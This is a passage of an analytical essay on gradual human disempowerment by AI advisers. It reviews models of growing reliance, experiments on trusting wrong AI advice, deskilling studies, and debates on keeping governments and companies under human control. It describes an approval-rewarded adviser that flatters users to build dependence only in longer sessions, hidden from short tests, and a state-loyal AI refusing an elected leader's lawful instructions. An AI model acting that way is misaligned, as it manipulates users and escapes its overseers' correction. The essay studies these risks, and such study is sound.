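where h is how far the adviser's messages build reliance and d is how fast reliance fades. The second term shrinks as e grows, because she has less independent behaviour left to give up.

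Suppose h is 0.1, d is 0.05, and she starts with no reliance. Her reliance is 10% after one round, 18.5% after two and 25.7% after three. After ten rounds it is about 54%, and it eventually levels off at h/(h + d), or 67%. So reliance can keep growing without becoming total. If h were 0.01, it would level off at 17%. If reliance never faded, any positive h would eventually bring it close to 100%.

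Reliance also falls more slowly than it grows. If the adviser stopped building reliance after the tenth round, her reliance would take about 14 more rounds to fall back to 27%, a level it first passed soon after the third round.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he follows the route turn by turn and could not find the way on his own. He still chooses the destination, but he no longer overrules the assistant on the route.

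### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee herself no matter what the adviser says. Oberman calculates it from the best plan the person could make without listening to the adviser, assuming that the adviser then sends the messages that are worst for her. In the simplest case, she chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Alone, she would always do the hard task. If an adviser kept recommending the easy one, she would do it in a share e of rounds, where e is her reliance on the adviser. She can therefore guarantee herself only 1 − e per round, which is 0.46 at 54% reliance.

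Like Pettit's idea of domination, this counts what the adviser could do to her, even if it never would.

On this definition, a person has less power the more she relies on an adviser, as long as the adviser can recommend anything she could have done by herself, including carrying on as before. Such an adviser can achieve anything it could have achieved if she relied on it less, by sometimes recommending what she would have done anyway. It can also use the extra influence against her. The result can fail if the adviser can't recommend all of her options. For example, an adviser that wanted her to do A but could only say "do B" would be better off if she ignored it. A language model can recommend almost anything, so it easily meets the condition.

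The model's harshest assumption is that a prime minister obeys her adviser blindly in a fixed share of rounds, e. She might approve 95% of its recommendations because they are good, and still refuse at once if it told her to sell the reservoirs to a friend. The e that determines what she can guarantee would then be much lower than 95%. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't show how much control she has lost. That depends on whether she would notice bad advice, which experiments can test.

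### Sixteen rounds but not fifteen

Oberman also asks when an adviser would deliberately build reliance. Suppose its developers reward it for the user's approval, and a more reliant user approves more because she second-guesses it less. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that flatters her. The flattering answer lowers her approval by 0.1 in that round but raises her reliance by up to 0.01. Each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 to her approval in every later round. The adviser gives each round 5% less weight than the one before, and her reliance does not fade during a session.

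In a 15-round session, a flattering answer at the start increases the adviser's later reward by 0.097, slightly less than the reward it gives up by flattering. In a 16-round session the increase is 0.102, which is more than it gives up. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to build some reliance only in the longer session, even though the adviser and the way it is rewarded are the same in both. Developers who tested it only in short conversations would not see it build reliance.

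This incentive comes entirely from rewarding approval. A sincerely aligned adviser aims to get the prime minister what she wants rather than to win her approval, so it has no reason to make her dependent by giving her a worse answer. But her reliance could still grow. In Oberman's equation, h depends on the adviser's messages rather than the quality of its advice, but the arithmetic is the same if good results persuade her to stop checking. Aghion and Tirole's principal stops informing herself for much the same reason.

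Oberman finds the same loss of power with a benevolent adviser that only ever recommends what the person would have done by herself. The person gets the full value of 1 every round, but the value she can guarantee still falls to 1 − e. Oberman's explanation is that the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being benevolent. How much this should worry her depends on how likely the adviser is to change, for instance because the developer replaces it with a new version or someone tampers with it.

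### Caps and memory resets

| Safeguard | What it fixes | What it does not fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A check at launch that the person does not yet rely on the adviser | Nothing that happens later | Reliance can grow from zero the next day |
| A cap on reliance, which someone outside the relationship enforces | Limits how much of her guarantee she can lose from then on | The incentive to build reliance up to the cap, and any harm already done |
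| A memory reset between short sessions | Removes the incentive to build reliance, if sessions end before it pays | Trust that she brings to the session or develops during it, and any harm already done |

Harm already done can be large even under a strict cap on reliance. Oberman gives an example of a world that can fall into a bad state and never leave it. If an adviser pushes towards that state every round and reliance is capped at 10%, the chance that the world has fallen into it after 20 rounds is 88%.

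A reset is meant to remove an incentive that an aligned adviser does not have. It might not reduce reliance much either, since wiping an AI's memory does not change its user's habits. A cap would be more useful, but it would lead to more mistakes. Suppose a government made a fifth of its decisions without the adviser. If the adviser is right 99% of the time and the government alone 70%, mistakes would rise from 10 to 68 per 1,000 decisions. Someone would also have to enforce the cap, and Oberman notes that the people in any institution that did so would be using AI advisers themselves.

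The model assumes that the person's wants stay fixed and that her unaided ability never declines, though Oberman expects it to. Both assumptions make the model too optimistic. The model also ignores what she might learn from the advice. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, using the advice without obeying it. A prime minister who learned from her adviser in this way might become harder to mislead over time.

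### Advice that changes what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change them. Complex goals are hard to satisfy, and it may be easier to get people to want simpler things. They doubt that people would notice. Psychological research suggests that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they intended, and they would feel the same if someone else had shaped the intention.

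Mitelut and colleagues define agency roughly as the future availability of goals that are good for a person and that she could achieve. They want AI systems to assess their own effects on agency separately from whether people approve of their recommendations. The assessment would penalize any reduction in a goal's value, so that a large gain in one goal could not justify losing the others. However, their formula multiplies the penalty by the goal's remaining value, so a goal that disappears completely incurs no penalty, which is presumably a mistake.

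They also simulate people who take recommendations from truthful AI systems that never coerce anyone. Only two conditions are needed for these people to lose agency and have fewer options over time. Some choices must be more rewarding or more likely to succeed than others, and a recommendation must affect how much the person values the choice. The AI can change people's goals drastically even when its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

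The title claims more than the argument supports. Mitelut and colleagues define an intent-aligned AI as one that maximises the approval it expects from a human, so the incentive they describe for an AI to simplify people's goals has the same origin as Oberman's incentive to build reliance. An adviser that sincerely wanted to give the prime minister what she wants now would not consider it a success if she came to want less. But the feedback loop in the simulations requires no bad motive. If roads usually get finished on time and railways don't, an honest adviser will recommend roads more often. If the prime minister comes to value what it recommends, she may stop thinking about railways.

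Their remedy is also a problem for anyone who wants people to stay in control. They think AI systems, not humans, will increasingly have to judge how an action affects human agency, so the adviser would decide how much control people needed to keep.

### Whether people notice bad advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's reliance on an AI assistant changes over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants had learned about whether to trust it.

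When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Apparently, people could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant was reliable. Even with feedback, an assistant that had been right four times could often persuade people to accept a false answer on the fifth question.

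In these results, reliance was high from the start, rather than rising gradually as in Oberman's model, and it fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Five short conversations can't show what happens over years, but they suggest that people begin by trusting an AI adviser and need a reason to stop. In another of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

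Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose an AI model that nearly always got these details wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. In another, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 on average, while people with access to AI got 10% right and rated theirs at 76.

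Small payments helped a little. When participants gained or lost ten cents per answer and saw a reminder before every question, they asked the AI for advice less often, but they still declined to answer only 8% of the time with AI, compared with 41% without it. A prime minister has much more at stake, so she might be more careful. But declining to decide is an uninformed principal's main leverage in Aghion and Tirole's model, and she loses it if a fluent answer always makes her feel ready to act.

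Both sets of experiments involved wrong advice, whereas a superintelligence would seldom be wrong about facts, so following it would usually be good judgement. The experiments are still relevant because people had trouble recognising an unreliable adviser without outside information, which governments often get late or not at all. For example, a prime minister who follows a recommendation to build a dam will never see how the alternative would have turned out.

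### What people already hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to disempower the user, and did not read the conversations themselves.

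Their ratings cover three kinds of distortion. An AI might distort a user's view of reality by confirming that the government is following her. It might distort her value judgements by declaring that her partner is in the wrong before she has worked out what she thinks is acceptable. Or it might distort her actions by writing every message she sends to someone she is dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against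 their own values. Some had sent messages the AI wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These last two rates are probably underestimates, because users who regret something may not go back and tell the AI.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, but gave ratings well below average when they had apparently acted against their values. The higher ratings fit Oberman's assumption that reliant users approve more, but they compare different conversations and don't show that anyone's approval rose as their reliance grew. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. Training on its scores would therefore neither strongly encourage dependence nor prevent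 it.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers could not say why. People may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study looks at conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether any individual came to rely on Claude more. Studies that follow the same people have found little sign of steady growth in reliance so far. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers assigned people to five weeks of social and emotional AI use. They became more attached to the AI but did not report becoming more dependent on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week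 experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI. Those with a flattering AI came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring its advice to that of friends and family. The difference appeared early and persisted. A few weeks may be too short to detect a habit that takes years to form, but neither result resembles the first ten rounds of the worked example.

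### Whether people lose the skill to refuse

Refusing advice is useful only if a person can come up with a better, or at least tolerable, alternative. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI help weakens that ability. They gave participants fraction problems to solve. Some participants had an AI assistant that knew the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI got 57% right, while people who had worked alone got 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI users also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

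That experiment probably exaggerated the effect, because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first part, and weak participants could pass that part with AI's help. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The AI group then scored 71% and the group without AI scored 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Part of the gap may also come from missed practice, since the group without AI had just solved 11 similar problems by themselves.

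How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who mostly asked it for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. People chose how to use it, so Liu and colleagues can't be sure that asking for answers caused the difference. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chess, citing research by Riedl and Bogert in which players improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with AI feedback. A prime minister who asked her adviser to explain the trade-offs might therefore keep more of her judgement than one who asked what to do, though she would need time to hear the explanations.

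The evidence from experienced professionals is mixed. Doctors who perform colonoscopies can use AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the drop.

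A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference well within chance. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss. The AI did not help the experienced doctors even while they were using it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues,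 2025), a study of only six doctors, reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By the same reasoning, the prime minister can forget how to draft a budget and stay in control as long as she can recognise one that doesn't do what she wanted. The studies of fractions and colonoscopies don't measure that ability.

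### Leaders who already ask AI

Some politicians already consult chatbots. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them, for instance, what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not give them sensitive information. According to *The Guardian*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, said "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" and warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it.

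In March 2025, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sharma and colleagues also mention signs that MPs use AI to help write speeches.

Albania went further, at least on paper, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025. The official decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human kept the formal authority.

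None of these reports shows how often a leader followed the advice or what he would have done without it. Kristersson's account suggests that he used chatbots to challenge his own views and did not simply approve whatever they recommended. Shulman expects politicians to get into trouble for ignoring a trusted AI adviser, whereas Kristersson got into trouble in 2025 for consulting chatbots.

### Fewer mistakes to learn from

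Mistakes reduced people's reliance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Today's chatbots make mistakes, and a much better adviser would give people fewer reasons to pull back. In Oberman's model, reliance fades with disuse, but suppose it fades because users catch errors. If a new adviser made a tenth as many errors, d might fall from 0.05 to 0.005. With h still at 0.1, reliance would level off at 95% instead of 67%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured h or d for a real adviser over several years. But the example suggests that people's modest dependence on today's systems is weak evidence that they would stay independent of a superintelligence.

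People who use present-day AI also still get plenty of practice. The doctors steered the instrument, removed the growths and treated the patients, while the AI only marked possible growths on the screen. A superintelligent adviser could help with every part of a minister's work, including deciding which of its own recommendations to check. To keep her skills, she would have to set aside time to work without it, knowing that her country would get worse decisions while she did.

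Refusing advice could become less practical even for someone who never formed a habit of obeying it. Suppose a prime minister has an adviser that is right 99% of the time, and her government alone is right 70% of the time. Doing without the adviser for 1,000 decisions would lead to 290 extra mistakes. If her government's unaided accuracy then fell to 60% and a new version of the adviser reached 99.9%, doing without it for 1,000 decisions would lead to 399 extra mistakes.

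## Whether groups and states can keep decisions in human hands under competition

If a prime minister did without her adviser so that her government stayed practised at making decisions, she would be accepting those 399 extra mistakes on behalf of a whole country, and rival countries might not do the same. She also might not have the authority to ignore the adviser. In the examples so far it has served her personally, but a government's AI could instead serve the cabinet, the state or the law, and these can conflict.

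### Whom a government's AI serves

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit describes a dilemma that aligned AI creates for a republic such as the United States. If the government's AI systems are loyal to the state, no human has real power over them, and officials just approve what the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight a dictatorship, so the first outcome seems more likely on his account.

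Davidson asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. It might well do so, but that wouldn't ensure that humans keep control of decisions, because people can be safe under a government that none of them directs.

Suppose the prime minister is behind in the polls and asks the government's AI to find a way to postpone the election. An AI loyal to her will look for one, while an AI loyal to the state may refuse, and most citizens would be glad if it did. But the AI loyal to the state might also refuse to close an intelligence agency that voters had elected her to close, because it judged that the state needed the agency.

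Civil servants in many democracies deal with this conflict by carrying out the lawful instructions of whoever wins the election. Giving an AI the same duty seems the best way out of Kulveit's dilemma, but somebody would still have to decide which instructions were lawful. If the AI decided, it would have the last word, and if the prime minister decided, the AI would in effect be loyal to her. Independent courts could decide, if judges could still assess for themselves the arguments that AI had written and summarised for them. A government with a majority can also change the law. A commenter on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a 2025 post by Greenblatt, imagines a government that requires every AI to put obedience to its laws first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrites the laws to give itself complete control.

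A country could also give its legislature, courts and cabinet separate AI systems. Nobody would command all of them, and when the systems gave conflicting advice, people would have to choose between them. But the 600 members of a legislature want different things, as do the ministers in a cabinet, so the same dilemma would arise on a smaller scale within each body.

### States that no longer need their citizens

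Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes from their wages, fight in the army and staff government offices. If AI systems did this work and generated the revenue, a state would have less reason to keep its people healthy, educated and content, and people could no longer pressure it by striking. Elections could continue, but the paper describes politicians asking AI what legislation to pass, how to write it, and even what the law currently is.

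*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, similarly argues that powerful actors will have an incentive to break the social contract once capital, resources and control over AI matter far more than people do. Drago and Laine think societies can still avoid this.

The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that governments with oil money can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The evidence is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. That is mildly encouraging for countries that have working elections before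 superintelligence arrives. But a state with superintelligent AI might not need people as soldiers and police, as even the richest oil state does.

Soldiers matter here because they can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Machines perfectly aligned with the plotters would have attacked. Citizens can refuse a government's demands partly because some of the people it would send against them might refuse too, so an obedient automated army would leave everyone except its commander less able to refuse.

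### Officials who lose the ability to object

Even if the law gives people the final say, they must be able to use it. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that each time AI systems bypass human officials, the officials lose some of the expertise and standing they need to contest the next decision.

In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to attract attention lead institutions to react to whatever causes the most outrage and to neglect slower problems. For example, an economist who can forecast a financial collapse leaves an agency because it keeps interrupting that work to deal with the latest emergency. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and cut it. In the end, people still vote and pass budgets, but nobody is left who can tell whether the AI's choices are good.

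An aligned adviser would not stir up outrage to get attention, but officials could lose their skills without any outrage. In Sahoo's model, an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions in the next year is

C(1 − δD − α)

where C is its capacity this year, D is the share of decisions it delegates, δ is the loss from delegating, and α is a further loss that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegated half its decisions and never used its capacity to object would have about 8% of it left after 18 years. If it used that capacity every year, it would have 48% left.

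Sahoo estimates that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. These estimates deserve little weight. The rates come from studies of rather different subjects, such as manufacturing outsourcing and prison privatisation. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, which largely builds in the conclusion that the loss is irreversible. Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages can't both be right, since the government spent more than $2 trillion in 2007.

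The model still helps separate the effects of delegating decisions from the effects of never practising them. If much of the loss comes from lack of practice, officials could keep much of their ability by arguing with advice, even if they usually end up accepting it. Sahoo treats a fall in the number of challenges as a sign of lost capacity, but challenges would also become rarer if the advice improved. A government could find out which was happening by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anybody objected.

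### A race between two teams

This kind of practice takes time and money, and governments that pay for it may lose ground to those that don't. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Krueger illustrates the problem with a simple model in which two teams of humans and AIs compete, with humans initially in charge of both. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on the condition that its humans are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in charge.

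Adding a condition can't improve the best result team B's AI could achieve, and will often make it worse, but the model doesn't show how much worse. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether team B would lose power once or keep losing it. He then proposed a more detailed version with two AI companies. One only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power, while the other, more careful company wants its humans to control as much as possible. The careful company's lead over its rival is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months.

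If developers have solved alignment, the careful company's AI can seek power just as its rival's does. It only has to keep its humans alive, which takes few resources, and let them decide how the resources it gains are used in the long run. So even if the winner takes everything, the careful company has almost a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is unsolved, Greenblatt supposes that the company spends a month on safety work, which succeeds half the time. The company then needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in two-sixths of cases, so its chance is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6.

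| Time the careful company spends on safety | Chance that it finishes first | Chance that its humans end up in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, because alignment is solved | 1/2 | Almost 1/2 |
| One month | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Two months | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Three months | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows extend Greenblatt's calculation, still assuming that the safety work succeeds half the time. They matter because he and Krueger disagree about how often the careful company would have to stop. Greenblatt thinks one delay might be enough, since AIs that were trying to keep humans in power would help align their successors. Krueger expects the choice to recur. He imagines an aligned AI truthfully telling its users that it can build a successor that will make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Some people will accept and pull ahead. If they accept seven times, the chance that every successor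 is aligned falls to 48%. Krueger adds that trusting even a perfectly aligned AI would be irresponsible without strong evidence, and that such evidence would be very expensive to get.

When keeping humans in charge reduces a country's power, whether the loss happens once or continues matters more over a long period than how large it is. If two countries begin with equal power and one loses 10% of its power once by keeping humans in charge, that country will have 47% of their combined power from then on. If its power instead shrinks by 1% a month relative to its rival's, its share will be 23% after ten years and about 0.2% after fifty.

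Greenblatt and Krueger also have different kinds of control in mind. The humans in Greenblatt's careful company need not decide anything until the race is over. Like the owners whose property he expects AI to look after, they only choose how to use what they gain. That kind of control is easy to keep. It passes the dependence test on the final outcome, but during the race the humans may understand very little of what their AI is doing. Krueger is thinking about people who make decisions along the way. He argues that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, it will be suicidal for an organisation to wait hours or weeks for people to meet. Greenblatt doesn't dispute this, since he would let an aligned AI make the decisions anyway.

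### Where delay is expensive

Another participant in that discussion compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a human $5,000 and runs five AI workers with the rest, while the other runs ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive is cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output. The participant answered that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take about 100% of today's output. Both shares would shrink as the economy grew, and if output rose a hundredfold, everybody could live at today's standard for about 1% of it.

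A company with a million AI workers could easily afford a human decision-maker's salary. But if the workers had to wait an hour for her approval, the company would lose a million hours of work, and more as the AI got faster. So the main disadvantage of keeping people in charge is probably delay, and how much delay matters depends heavily on the kind of decision. A navy that needed ten minutes of human thought before each shot would lose to one that needed none. But a finance ministry can spend a month choosing next year's tax rates and lose very little, because the rates don't apply until next year.

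In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that competition will erode human control in business and in war, where a modern army without AI would be outmatched. They expect that as AI-run operations speed up, people will need more AI to keep up, until switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. They don't measure how fast this is happening.

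The argument is most convincing where an opponent can exploit a short delay, as in combat or financial trading. It is weaker for decisions that set rules for years, such as whether to join an alliance or how to treat people who can no longer find work. Many of the most important collective decisions are like this, which leaves more room for human control than Krueger's weekly contest suggests. But slower rule-making might still reduce a country's growth a little each year, and as the example of the two countries shows, small annual losses can add up to a large one.

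### A representative for every citizen

Greenblatt's preferred remedies include giving every person an AI representative aligned with that person alone. It would invest her savings as competitively as anyone else's and warn her if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. He would also require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Many firms could then compete to offer the AI most loyal to its user, with restrictions to stop people from using it to make bioweapons. Greenblatt calls these proposals quick guesses and says the representatives would have to arrive before people had lost much of their power.

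In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit objects that companies and states will have AI too, and can afford more computing power. A person who sues a large corporation today faces better lawyers than her own, but they are human, so she has some chance of outwitting them. Kulveit expects his own cheap AI would lose to a corporation's best. Companies can also design their systems to share information and follow a single strategy, while the representatives of millions of citizens would pursue different aims. He still thinks people are better off with representatives than without them, but believes they also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

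Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested whether people with stronger AI agents get better deals. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models negotiated better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't realize they were losing out. A week of small trades among colleagues can't show how large the advantage would be in politics. But their failure to notice is a bad sign, because citizens who don't know that their representatives are outmatched won't ask for better ones.

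A commenter on Kulveit's essay proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative. These representatives would debate under fixed rules in a legislature the size of the population. The commenter thinks this would work only if the government also banned private AI agents from competing freely, since rich and reckless people would otherwise get ahead. The proposal would solve the problem of unequal representatives, but the government would then supply everyone's political adviser and could use that control to stay in office.

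The hardest question is what the representatives would bargain with. One of Greenblatt's commenters asks what an AI could do for a labourer who has lost her job to robots and has nothing that powerful people need. Good advice can't create bargaining power, but her vote would still count as much as a billionaire's, so a representative would help her most where the law already treats people equally. A commenter on Kulveit's essay thought that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. That might let redundant workers vote as a bloc, though Duvenaud is less hopeful about collective action.

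Representatives would mainly help with understanding and dependence. A citizen could learn what a bill would do to her street, and her objections would reach legislators in a form they could use. She would pass the refusal test only where she had a vote, property or something else to withhold. Her independence might decline, since an AI that advised her on politics every day would also influence what she wanted from politics. The public would have to pay for everybody's computing power, and might have to limit how much the rich could buy.

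### Hall's plan for "political superintelligence"

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has a more ambitious plan. *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026) calls for AI tools that help citizens, politicians and institutions see the world more accurately, understand trade-offs and contest power. Hall wants AI to inform voters and then to act as their delegates, and wants binding rules for the companies that own it.

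Some evidence suggests that better-informed voters get better government. In a study Hall cites, Snyder and Strömberg found that where American newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about them and legislators worked harder. Shulman's argument about trusted advisers and COVID-19 also depended on voters knowing whom to blame.

Hall's experiments have found many problems. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but not much from established newspapers. Agents given repetitive, grinding work were more likely to complain in Marxist terms. Others gave good advice on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse that advice. When Hall asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly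 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

A superintelligence would presumably make few of these mistakes, but somebody would still own it. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her AI delegate to lodge a complaint against the company that built it. The company could alter the delegate at any time. AI companies write, interpret and enforce the principles they publish for their models, and can change them whenever they like. Hall wants something closer to a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would expose any breach. A company could promise to accept review by outsiders with the power to halt its work, if its competitors did the same.

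The rules on ownership are the most valuable part of the plan, because they protect independence, which most other proposals ignore. A delegate that secretly favoured its maker could gradually lead its user to adopt the maker's aims. The information tools would help with understanding and the faithful delegates with dependence. Most of the burden would fall on AI companies, which would have to give up power. Hall admits that no current pressure is strong enough to make them do so.

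Hall also accepts that AI can't govern quickly if a person has to approve everything. He would insist on human oversight for a few decisions, such as whether to deploy a powerful new model, and relax it for many others.

### Decisions reserved for people

Sahoo would also reserve some decisions for people, but for a different reason. Under a rule of "irreducible deliberation", people would have to debate certain high-impact choices themselves, even though AI might choose better, because the ability to do so fades without use. The rule would deliberately slow these decisions. Sahoo would also protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems, so that governments could not divert the money in every crisis.

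Some states already build in delays of this kind. Sweden can change its fundamental laws only if parliament approves the change twice, with a general election in between. There is also a precedent for reserving a decision for humans. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But reserving a decision does little for understanding unless people also get time to think. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond, which is too little time to examine a plan before approving it.

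How much a group or state loses by keeping decisions in human hands depends on what people decide and whether they use AI to do it. Suppose a government makes 1,000 decisions a year and reserves the ten most important for people working without AI. If the people are right 70% of the time and the adviser 99%, mistakes rise from 10 to about 13 a year. But three of those mistakes would be among the ten most important decisions, and one might be a decision to go to war. When people choose between aims, such as helping farms and protecting rivers, there may be no right answer for the adviser to be better at finding, and the main disadvantage is delay. It therefore makes sense to reserve questions about which risks a country should accept for people, and to let AI answer questions such as which vaccine works.

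Reserving a decision for people makes the outcome depend on what they choose, and it can protect the independence of their choice if they debate their aims before hearing any advice. It also makes refusal safer if nothing changes until people agree. For example, when a Swedish constitutional amendment fails its second vote, the old law stays in force.

People could keep the reserved decisions and still lose the skill to make them. In a LessWrong discussion about handing government over to AI and perhaps taking it back later, a commenter argued that reviewing proposals exercises the ability to judge solutions but not the ability to come up with them. Reviewers may sound competent long after they have lost that second ability. Sahoo warns that official channels for objections could make matters worse by making decisions look legitimate when objections almost never succeed. To keep the ability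 to come up with solutions, officials would sometimes have to draft the options themselves, which would take longer still.

### Agreements between states

A country that reserves decisions for people puts itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. If both countries in the earlier example lost 1% of their power a month to human deliberation, neither would fall behind the other. This is the best argument for an international agreement.

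On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)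 reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

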